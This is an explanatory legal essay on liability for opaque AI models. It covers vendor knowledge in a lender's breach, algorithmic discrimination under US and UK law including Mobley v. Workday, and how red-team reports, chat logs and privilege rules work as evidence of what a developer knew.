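Suppose a vendor supplies an opaque credit model to an Australian lender. The vendor trained the model to predict profit, including late fees, so it approves many people who will struggle to repay. The lender tells every successful applicant that it has checked they can afford the loan.

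Of 10,000 borrowers, 800 (8%) could never have afforded their loans. They include 620 of the 1,000 borrowers in casual work, but only 180 of the other 9,000. The lender's managers know this and keep lending to casual workers for the late fees. If a court finds the lender's statements misleading and its lending unconscionable, the vendor's liability depends on what its own staff knew.

The vendor is not liable if it knew nothing about the statements or the bad loans, even if a careful vendor would have found the problem. It is in a stronger position than Lucas, who personally passed on a false figure.

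Knowing only that 8% of the loans were unaffordable would not normally be enough either. Honest lenders also make bad loans, and the overall rate does not show who suffers or what the lender tells them. That knowledge could be enough if the vendor also knew the lender had promised customers that the model never approved an unaffordable loan, because the vendor would then know the promise was false.

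Suppose the vendor audits the model and finds that 62% of loans to casual workers are unaffordable, compared with 2% of other loans. This resembles what Wills learned from the Sero audit, but Wills also knew that the college was removing its safeguards, and why. An analyst who has seen only the loan data might assume that the lender's staff check each approval before making an offer. Liability probably begins when someone responsible for the contract continues to supply the model despite knowing the audit results and knowing that the lender is still telling casual workers they can afford the loans and is profiting from their late fees. If the vendor instead warned the lender and suspended the service, it would be hard to argue that the vendor intentionally took part in what the lender did next.

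A file of complaints may supply the facts missing from the audit, because customers can describe what the lender told them. A manager who had read both would struggle to deny knowing the essential facts. Complaints alone are weaker evidence, since even forty of them might describe isolated mistakes. If nobody opened the file, and nobody was wilfully blind to its contents, the vendor has at most constructive knowledge. That is not enough, as Justice Gordon held in *Norcast v Bradken* (2013), a bid-rigging case summarised by the website Australian Competition Law.

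The vendor might also learn all this only after installing the model on the lender's computers, and then do nothing more. Wills raised a similar issue in the *Appellant's Submissions* to the High Court, asking whether a person can be liable for what they did before they knew the essential facts. The court did not have to decide this because it found that Wills had known those facts from the start. The argument would help a vendor less if it ran the model on its own servers, since it would take part again whenever it scored an applicant.

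### Which facts are essential?

The main uncertainty is which facts are essential when a breach consists of a pattern of outputs. The college made an identifiable decision to remove two safeguards, and the ACCC could prove that Wills knew about it. Nobody at the lender or the vendor decided at the start that the model should favour casual workers who would fall behind.

The vendor probably does not need to know why the model behaves as it does. An employer who knows that a truck's brakes fail on steep hills knows about the danger, even without knowing which part is faulty. The vendor also should not need to know the exact percentage, since Wills did not know how many students the changes would harm.

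After *Giorgianni*, a vendor must know more than that its model probably has a problem to be knowingly concerned in another's breach. If the vendor had checked a random sample of eight loans to casual workers and found five unaffordable, the true share of unaffordable loans to casual workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. This result would be a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the vendor already knew of a pattern.

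It may also matter whether the claim concerns one customer or the lender's whole practice. After the full audit, the vendor knows that most of the assurances to casual workers are false, but not which ones. If a single borrower sues over a misleading statement, the vendor can argue it knew only that the statement was probably false. That defence is much weaker against a claim of unconscionable conduct, because the statute expressly covers a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" and does not require an identified victim.

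Justice Beech-Jones left a similar question open for misleading statements made to large groups, saying that the knowledge required will depend on how the claimant frames the case. A regulator would therefore be wise to base its case on the lender's decision to keep using the model after the audit. Like the college's decision to drop its safeguards, that is a decision a person could have known about, and e-mails and minutes might prove that people at the vendor did.

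## Discrimination with and without intent

In the lender example, the vendor's audit showed that its credit model harmed casual workers far more often than other borrowers. If most of the casual workers were women, the same figures could also support a claim of sex discrimination. Whether anyone's state of mind mattered would depend on the country and the type of claim.

American law has two main types of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification, and it requires no intent. Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 has similar categories, called direct and indirect discrimination, but neither requires intent.

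| Type of claim | What the claimant must show | Intent required? | Can an employer justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected trait | Yes | Rarely |
| US disparate impact | A particular practice that disadvantages a protected group | No | Yes, if it is job-related and a business necessity |
| UK direct discrimination | Less favourable treatment because of a protected trait | No | Generally not, except for age |
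| UK indirect discrimination | A neutral practice that puts the claimant's group, and the claimant, at a disadvantage | No | Yes, if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |

In American law, discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, even though the department had nothing against women, because it had openly charged people according to their sex. With an opaque model, it is possible that nobody chose to use sex as a factor.

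Intent also affects what a claimant can recover. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a victim of disparate treatment can seek punitive damages and damages for distress, while a victim of disparate impact can generally obtain only remedies such as back pay and a court order. In Britain, if an employer proves that it did not intend its indirect discrimination, an employment tribunal must consider other remedies before it awards compensation.

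### Direct discrimination without a hostile motive

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. When Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to the pool, only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had no hostility towards men. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the council had directly discriminated against Mr James, because he would have swum free but for his sex.

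Lawyers have usually treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, assuming that a model applies the same rules to everybody. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some systems in common use discriminate directly. The distinction matters in practice because an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its model is accurate and useful, but generally has no such defence to direct discrimination.

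European and British case law offers two routes to their conclusion. A court can find that the decision-maker used a criterion inextricably linked to a protected trait, as pension age was in *James*, or that the trait influenced the decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include all three from the earlier article, concentrates on the first route because judges have never developed a test for unconscious bias that could apply to a machine.

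A model has proxy capacity if its inputs contain something inextricably linked to a protected trait. Proxy use occurs when the model relies on that information in a way that leaves someone worse off. For example, a face-recognition system may be able to infer skin colour from a photograph without using it to disadvantage anyone. In a simple linear model, an engineer can check for proxy use by reading the weight attached to an input. In a more complex model, the engineer has to change the input and see whether the result changes.

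Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool had learned to mark down CVs from graduates of two women's colleges, although nobody had programmed it to. That criterion could harm only women, just as a rule against hiring pregnant applicants would, so there is a strong argument that it was directly discriminatory. A model that marked down applicants from a postcode where 80% of residents were Black would also harm the other 20%, so a court would normally treat it as indirect discrimination, unless the employer had chosen the postcode to keep Black applicants out.

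The argument is less secure when a model combines many weak clues. Mishcon de Reya suggests that a set of factors could amount to direct discrimination if together they formed a perfect proxy, even one that no human could have foreseen, but knows of no court that has considered this. Learned proxies are rarely perfect. In *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a bakery had not discriminated directly against a gay customer by refusing to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage, because people of any sexual orientation might support gay marriage. A combination of clues that identified women with 95% accuracy would also misidentify some men as women, so a court might well call it indirect discrimination, even though the effect on the women it rejected would be the same.

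Under British law, an employer can already be liable for a manager's unconscious bias, which the manager by definition did not notice. Critics could also object that an employer might become liable, with no defence, for a correlation it had no means of discovering, but the law already accepts that result for human decisions.

Opacity may also help the claimant in Britain. Once the claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer direct discrimination, the employer must show that the protected trait played no part in the decision. Mishcon de Reya thinks this may be nearly impossible for an employer that cannot explain its model. In an American disparate treatment claim, the burden of proving intent stays with the claimant, so an unexplained model usually helps the employer.

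### A disparate impact example

Suppose an employer's screening model selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 500 Black applicants for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.6. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally evidence of adverse impact. The model would have had to select 120 Black applicants to reach that threshold.

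The employer might first dispute the statistics. Chance is not a plausible explanation here, because a gap this large would arise less than once in a million times if the model were equally likely to select each applicant. If each group had only 50 applicants and the model selected 15 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The guideline is therefore a rough screening tool, and courts also look at statistical significance.

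Next, the employer might explain the gap. Perhaps it requires a professional licence, which 600 of the white applicants and 180 of the Black applicants hold, and the model selects half of the licence holders in each group. That would produce the same selection rates of 30% and 18%. The dispute would then be about whether the job needs the licence. If the employer proves that it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

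A ratio of 0.6 is weak evidence of intent because it could have very different causes. The model might be applying the licence requirement, it might have learned from the decisions of managers who preferred white applicants, or someone might have chosen its inputs in order to exclude Black applicants. A ratio above 0.8 would not rule out intent either, since the employer could have deliberately rejected a smaller number of people because of their race.

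British law has no four-fifths rule, but the ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) helps people challenging opaque models. In that case, older candidates and those from ethnic minorities were less likely to pass a test for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage themselves.

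An employer's strongest justification will often be that the model predicts success at work. Kelly-Lyth (2023) questions this in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, which deals mainly with EU law. She imagines a model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because those traits match the people the company promoted quickly. If the company's managers are biased towards men, the model will accurately predict the results of that bias. A court should therefore ask what the accuracy figure measures, and whether the employer could reasonably have obtained an equally accurate model with less bias. On her account, saving money is unlikely to be a sufficient aim.

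### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of these rules is a case against Workday, whose software helps employers process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued for both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

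Workday argued that it only sold software and was not an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument. The federal statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function such as hiring to it. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. By contrast, a spreadsheet maker would not be an agent if an employer used its software to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet would play no part in deciding whom to hire.

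Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the statutes did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for it. Treating the vendor as an agent closes this gap because the company that knew about the screening then also has the legal duty.

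Mobley argued that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, but Lin held that awareness was not enough to show intent and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She allowed him to seek to restore them if evidence of intent emerged. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by employers. Under California law, that claim required Workday to have known of the employers' wrongdoing, but Mobley had not alleged that it knew or identified any employer that discriminated. The disparate impact claims survived, though at that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

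In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The standard at that stage is low, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and courts look more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence. HR Dive reports that Workday later cited decisions of two federal appeals courts to argue that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. According to the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a ruling on 1 June held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the claimants may have to prove impact without it.

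More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse the claimants permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported the same rejections from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

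### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Lin's distinction between awareness and intent goes back to *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). For many state jobs, Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed the examination above every non-veteran who passed. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the third-highest score for one job, but the state ranked her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores.

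Massachusetts legislators knew that giving veterans priority would keep women out of the best jobs. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that a policy is unconstitutional discrimination only if the decision-maker chose or reaffirmed it at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", its harmful effect on a group. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, and would have had the same reason to do so if more of them had been women.

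This is stricter than the mental element for many crimes, because the legislators' near-certainty about the result would count as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code* and could amount to oblique intent in England. The *Feeney* Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that legislators wanted it, but thought the inference failed here because the law's legitimate purpose explained the effect. Justice Marshall, dissenting, would have required the state to prove that sex had played no part in its choice. *Feeney* concerned the Constitution, but courts have used the same reasoning in employment cases, including the appeals court decisions that Lin followed.

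### Keeping a biased model after an audit

An employer that reads an audit and keeps its model has reaffirmed a policy in *Feeney*'s sense, but the audit alone does not show why the employer kept it. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.6 keeps its model because replacing it would take a year and the existing one predicts performance well. It has acted in spite of the effect on Black applicants. It may still be liable for disparate impact, but its decision to keep the model is weak evidence of disparate treatment.

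The inference becomes much stronger if the employer gives up nothing by changing. Suppose the vendor offers an equally accurate version at the same price, with a ratio of 0.9, which an engineer could install in an afternoon. If the employer refuses, it is tolerating the harm for no obvious benefit. Managers might have refused out of inertia or distrust of the vendor, so a court would want to see their messages and know whether they departed from their usual procedure. Evidence that the same managers had promptly replaced another model that disadvantaged white applicants to a similar extent would be particularly damaging.

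Discrimination also differs from the spoofing example, in which the profit was known to come from deceiving other traders. A screening model's effect on Black applicants is usually a by-product of selecting people for other reasons. But suppose a lender learns that its pricing model makes most of its profit by charging Black borrowers more than white borrowers with the same credit risk, and keeps the model for that profit. The lender would say it was exploiting customers who compare fewer offers, whatever their race. That defence would be hard to sustain if the lender knew the model charged Black borrowers more even when they compared as many offers as white borrowers.

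The audit matters less to liability in Britain. If the model discriminates directly, the employer was liable before it knew. If the discrimination is indirect, refusing to use an equally effective alternative will usually defeat the employer's justification. Knowledge can still affect the remedy. In *J H Walker v Hussain* (1996), an employer had banned holidays during a busy period that included Eid. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a tribunal could infer an intention to discriminate from the employer's knowledge of how the ban would affect its Muslim staff. An American court applying *Feeney* would probably have required more than knowledge.

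### The opposite risk under Ricci

An employer that responds to an audit by changing results according to race may commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven held promotion examinations in its fire department. For the rank of lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was about 54% of the white pass rate. No Black candidate scored high enough for any of the immediate vacancies for lieutenant or captain. Fearing a disparate impact claim, the city discarded the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

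The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The city had rejected the results because too many of the successful candidates were white. The Court held that this was disparate treatment unless the city had a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the examinations were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that an employer should need only good cause to doubt that its test was fair, because otherwise it could be sued whichever course it took.

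The screening employer therefore cannot safely add ten points to every Black applicant's score or set a lower pass mark for them. Title VII has banned race-based adjustments to employment test results since 1991. The employer could more safely remove an input unrelated to the job, or retrain the model on better data before using it on anyone. The Court said in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

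Many technical methods for reducing bias fall between these two responses. They often use racial data during training to shrink the gap, but the finished model never receives an applicant's race. The employer has a good argument that this is test design, particularly if it changes the model only for future applicants and takes nothing from people who have already succeeded. A rejected white applicant could reply that the employer chose the new model because of its racial results. *Ricci* does not settle that dispute, and in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

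British law also protects every racial group from direct discrimination, so adding points by race would normally be unlawful there too. An exception allows an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group, but only over someone equally qualified.

### Federal retreat and different state rules

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate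 impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that it funds.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private claimants can still rely on it, as Mobley is doing. But without a government investigation, they must find their own experts and fight for access to the model, which few rejected applicants can afford to do alone.

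Trump justified the change in his order by arguing that disparate impact presumes discrimination from unequal results and pushes employers to take race into account to protect themselves. *Ricci* shows that this danger is real. In a further order in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which had not yet taken effect. He argued that it might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes between groups. This argument is less convincing against Title VII, because Title VII lets an employer defend an accurate model by proving that it measures something the job requires.

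Supporters of disparate impact reply that intent is easy to hide and that neutral rules can preserve the effects of past discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had openly confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department, then introduced diploma and test requirements unrelated to the jobs. Opaque models strengthen this argument, because a model can learn from biased decisions without anybody at the company wanting or noticing the result, and most of that harm would have no remedy if claimants had to prove intent.

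The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, which includes a defence for some violations that companies discover through testing. Legislators had dropped an earlier bill that would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

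The argument for the Texas rule is that it reserves penalties for deliberate wrongdoing and spares companies from liability for patterns they did not choose. It also gives small businesses more certainty when they buy a model they cannot examine. But the rule hardly covers bias that a model learns from unequal data, which is the most common kind. Its effect is also limited because it does not displace Title VII or the Texas employment statute, both of which allow disparate impact claims.

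Other states have kept or extended liability without intent. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring and other employment decisions, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. California's regulations of October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination rules, including those on disparate impact, to automated decision systems. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that also cover automated tools.

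*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state, but it may change little in a disparate impact claim, where the employer could not escape liability by blaming its software anyway. It could matter more in a disparate treatment claim if it stops an employer from arguing that the model, not a manager, made the decision. The claimant would presumably still have to prove that somebody intended to discriminate.

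The employer with the ratio of 0.6 would therefore face different state rules in Texas and Illinois. The Texas attorney general could not win a case under the state's AI statute on that figure alone. In Illinois, a rejected applicant could rely on the model's effect without proving that anyone at the company intended to discriminate. Title VII would apply in both states, though the applicant would probably have to enforce it without the EEOC's help.

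## Test records and interpretability findings as evidence

The people suing Workday may never see its bias tests, but their disparate impact claim does not require proof of what anyone there knew. When a claim requires proof of knowledge, the developer's test records may be the only good evidence.

Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a model behave harmfully, tests version 4 of a medicines chatbot. The team asks about one pair of drugs in 200 ways, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 30 times. On 10 March the team sends a report to the developer's head of safety. The developer releases version 5 in April. In June, version 5 recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, who follows the advice, falls ill and sues in an American federal court. To win, the patient must prove that the developer knew about the defect.

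### Preservation and disclosure

The company may have deleted the report before anyone sues. An American company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect litigation, but before then it can usually delete them under an ordinary retention policy. When a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company only if it intended to keep them from its opponent.

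*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. The patient's lawyers should therefore ask the developer straight away to keep a copy of version 5.

Courts can order a company to keep records it would normally delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes such an order from May 2025, in copyright cases that newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pre-trial disputes in those cases, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs even when users had deleted their conversations. That general duty ended in September 2025.

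The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material unless it is privileged or the burden would be disproportionate. Chat logs are harder to produce than a single red-team report because there are so many of them and they contain users' private conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. The copyright claimants asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million with identifying details removed. It later resisted handing over all 20 million, but lost in January 2026.

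In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used statistics to decide how many logs were enough. Music publishers wanted exchanges with Claude about song lyrics. Both sides accepted a 95% confidence level and an expected rate of 6 relevant exchanges in 100,000. The standard formula for the sample size is:

*n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)*

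Here *p* is the expected rate, 0.00006, and *e* is the margin of error as a share of that rate. The publishers wanted a margin of 5%, which requires about 25.6 million exchanges. Anthropic proposed 25%, which requires about 1 million. The judge chose roughly 11.3% and ordered 5 million, enough to contain about 300 relevant exchanges.

A sample like this can show how often a model did something, but not whether anyone at the developer had noticed.

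### The Catch-22 facing claimants

Cen, Ismael and Zheng studied disputes over AI and older automated systems and found a "Catch-22" in which claimants often cannot justify a request for evidence without first seeing it. Developers also have an advantage in models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties fought over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for prosecutors. The defendant in *State v. Pickett* (2021) won access partly because experts had already audited a similar program and found a design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have found it from the documentation. But the experts had that program's code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

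Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant cannot prove the case with the existing evidence but could with the developer's level of access. The judge then compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. Finally, the developer can offer a safer, equally useful alternative.

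Suppose the baseline in the patient's case is worth $100,000 to the patient and has an expected cost of $20,000 to the developer, a ratio of 5. A request for red-team reports worth $300,000, with an expected cost of $50,000, has a ratio of 6 and passes the second step. A request for the full model, worth $400,000 with an expected cost of $10 million, has a ratio of 0.04 and fails. These ratios are rough, because both figures are guesses and the developer supplies most of the information about its own risk.

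Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer worried about trade secrets might keep its code private but let an expert test the model under supervision. This could work well in a dispute about what the model does, but it is poorly suited to showing what the developer knew. The patient could not learn by questioning version 5 whether the head of safety had read the report of 10 March, because only internal documents and testimony can settle that.

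### Privilege over red-team reports

American law has two main protections for lawyers' work. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation and is strongest for a lawyer's own opinions and strategy.

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, think privilege probably covers red-teaming that lawyers direct to advise on legal compliance, but probably not routine testing to improve a product, even if a lawyer takes part. They recommend separate teams for legal risks and ordinary testing. The retailer Target did something similar after a data breach, and a court protected the investigation its lawyers had directed.

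The report of 10 March came from ordinary safety testing, so the developer would probably have to produce it. Even if the report were privileged, the facts in it would not be. The patient's lawyers could question the head of safety under oath about what she knew of the dangerous doses, including anything she had learned only from the report. They would still be worse off without the report, because she could forget figures that it recorded.

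Eichen and colleagues also advise companies to show privileged results only to employees who need them. This helps preserve the privilege, but it may keep the results from the people who approve releases. If a privileged warning never reaches them, whether the company knew will again depend on the rules of attribution.

Legal advice privilege is narrower in English law. Since *Three Rivers (No 5)* in 2003, it has covered communications between a company's lawyers and the employees authorised to seek their advice, but not information that lawyers gather from other staff. A developer could claim litigation privilege over a red-team report only if it commissioned the report mainly for a lawsuit it reasonably expected.

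A document does not become privileged just because someone later sends it to a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant could not withhold documents he had prepared with Claude and then given to his lawyers. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* stresses that he had acted without his lawyers' direction, on a platform whose terms did not promise confidentiality. If the head of safety asked a public chatbot whether her company could be liable for the dangerous doses, her questions could become some of the best evidence against the company.

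### OpenAI's messages about deleted books

The copyright cases against OpenAI show how these rules apply to evidence of a developer's state of mind. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an online "shadow library". OpenAI made two datasets from the books, used both to train early GPT models, and deleted both in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI want to know why it deleted the datasets. If they can prove OpenAI infringed their copyright wilfully, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work.

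In October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the internal messages and e-mails the claimants had requested, because they did not qualify as legal advice (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). The following month she held that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about the deletion. One of her reasons was that OpenAI had denied acting wilfully, which she treated as a claim to have acted in good faith.

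The district judge, Stein (2026), set that second order aside in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He held that OpenAI revealed no legal advice when it told the claimants that it had deleted the datasets "due to non-use". He also said that a company opens its legal advice to inspection if it asserts an honest belief that its conduct was lawful, but not if it only denies wilfulness, which the claimants have to prove.

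OpenAI kept its lawyers' messages private by telling the court that it would not present a good-faith defence, so its employees cannot testify that they thought their conduct was lawful. A developer in the patient's case would face a similar choice between presenting that defence and keeping its legal advice private. If the head of safety testified that she thought the release was legal because the company's lawyers had approved it, the patient could ask to see the lawyers' advice. The head of safety could more safely testify that she thought the engineers had repaired the defect, because that belief is about the chatbot, not the law.

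Informal records can be more revealing than reports written for colleagues. Bloomberg Law reports in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, along with 88 million logs from before the company added a filter against reproducing protected text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that a witness speaking for OpenAI was not "sufficiently or properly prepared". Preparation matters because such a witness testifies to what the company knows, not just what they know personally.

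### When lawyers test a chatbot

The main rulings on test prompts concern tests that developers' opponents ran on chatbots. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors' lawyers had prompted ChatGPT to see whether its answers would show that it had been trained on their clients' books. They put the results that supported their claim in the complaint. OpenAI wanted the rest too, and a magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them.

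The district judge reversed that order, holding that the prompts were protected as opinion work product because they showed how the lawyers thought about questioning ChatGPT. The plaintiffs had waived protection only for the prompts in their complaint (McGuireWoods, 2024). The *Concord* court followed this reasoning in May 2025, when Anthropic asked for all the publishers' unsuccessful prompts.

The publishers' legal position changed once they planned to present their tests through witnesses. Cox and Dabdoub (2026) report in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* that in December 2025 the court ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output from a later investigation by their investigators and witnesses, including failed attempts. The court reasoned that a party presenting its successful attempts had to let its opponent see all the attempts. Prompts that lawyers had written but no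 testifying witness had used remained protected.

The same reasoning should apply to a developer that presents 200 clean results to prove that version 5 was safe. The patient then has a strong argument for seeing any failed runs the developer left out.

### Getting the report before a jury

A document the patient has obtained may still be inadmissible. Hearsay rules generally stop a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a claimant can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's work and the employee made it while working there. The testers' report meets both conditions, as would a message from one of them complaining that the chatbot was "going to hurt someone".

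A customer's complaint is not the company's own statement, but the patient could still use it to show that the company had received a warning, whether or not the warning was accurate. Hearsay rules apply to statements by people, so they do not cover the chatbot's answers. An answer describing a defect in the chatbot would therefore not be an employee's admission.

Rule 407 limits the use of later safety repairs as evidence. If the developer blocks questions about the two drugs in July, after the patient's injury, the patient cannot use that change to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to make their products safer. The patient could still use the change for another purpose, such as showing that a block was possible if the developer denies it. The rule might also restrict what the Tumbler Ridge claimants can prove with OpenAI's decision to relax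 its criteria for contacting the police.

A repair made before the injury falls outside the rule. If the developer had blocked the same questions for hospital customers in May, the block would be strong evidence that somebody there knew of the danger. Several federal appeals courts have also held that an investigation after an accident is not a repair. An internal analysis written in July might therefore be admissible, and it could describe what employees had known in the spring.

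Under Rule 702, a party offering expert evidence must show that the expert probably used enough facts and applied a reliable method properly. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether researchers have tested and published the method, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* notes that most AI-generated evidence comes in through an expert witness. McLane Middleton's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* describes a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to most machine-generated evidence offered without an expert.

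A tester can describe the 30 dangerous answers she saw without being an expert, but estimating how many patients would have received such an answer requires expertise, because the red team chose its questions to provoke dangerous answers and ordinary users did not. The patient may not need that estimate to prove knowledge. A memo may also prove what its recipient had been told, even if the method behind its findings is too experimental to prove how the chatbot works.

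### What a record must show

To prove actual knowledge, a record should answer five questions:

1. Who saw it, and does the law attribute that person's knowledge to the company?
2. Did they see it before the harm, while they could still do something?
3. Did it describe this danger, or only a general tendency to make mistakes?
4. Was it reliable enough for the reader to believe?
5. Did it concern the version that caused the harm?

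The report of 10 March is strong on timing and specificity. An e-mail receipt would help show that the head of safety had read it, and a worried reply would be better evidence. The number of tests is large enough to rule out a fluke, since 30 failures in 200 attempts suggest a true failure rate of about 10% to 20% for questions of that kind. The report's main weakness is that it covers an earlier version, so the patient must show that version 5 kept the defect and that the head of safety knew or strongly suspected this. A message saying that the developer had released version 5 "without the dosing fix" would provide the missing evidence.

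| Record | Who saw it, and when | Specificity and reliability | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | Testers and named recipients, usually before release | Often specific, but the questions may be unlike those of ordinary users | Often an earlier one |
| Chat logs | Perhaps nobody until the lawsuit | An exact record of what the chatbot wrote | Usually the one that caused the harm |
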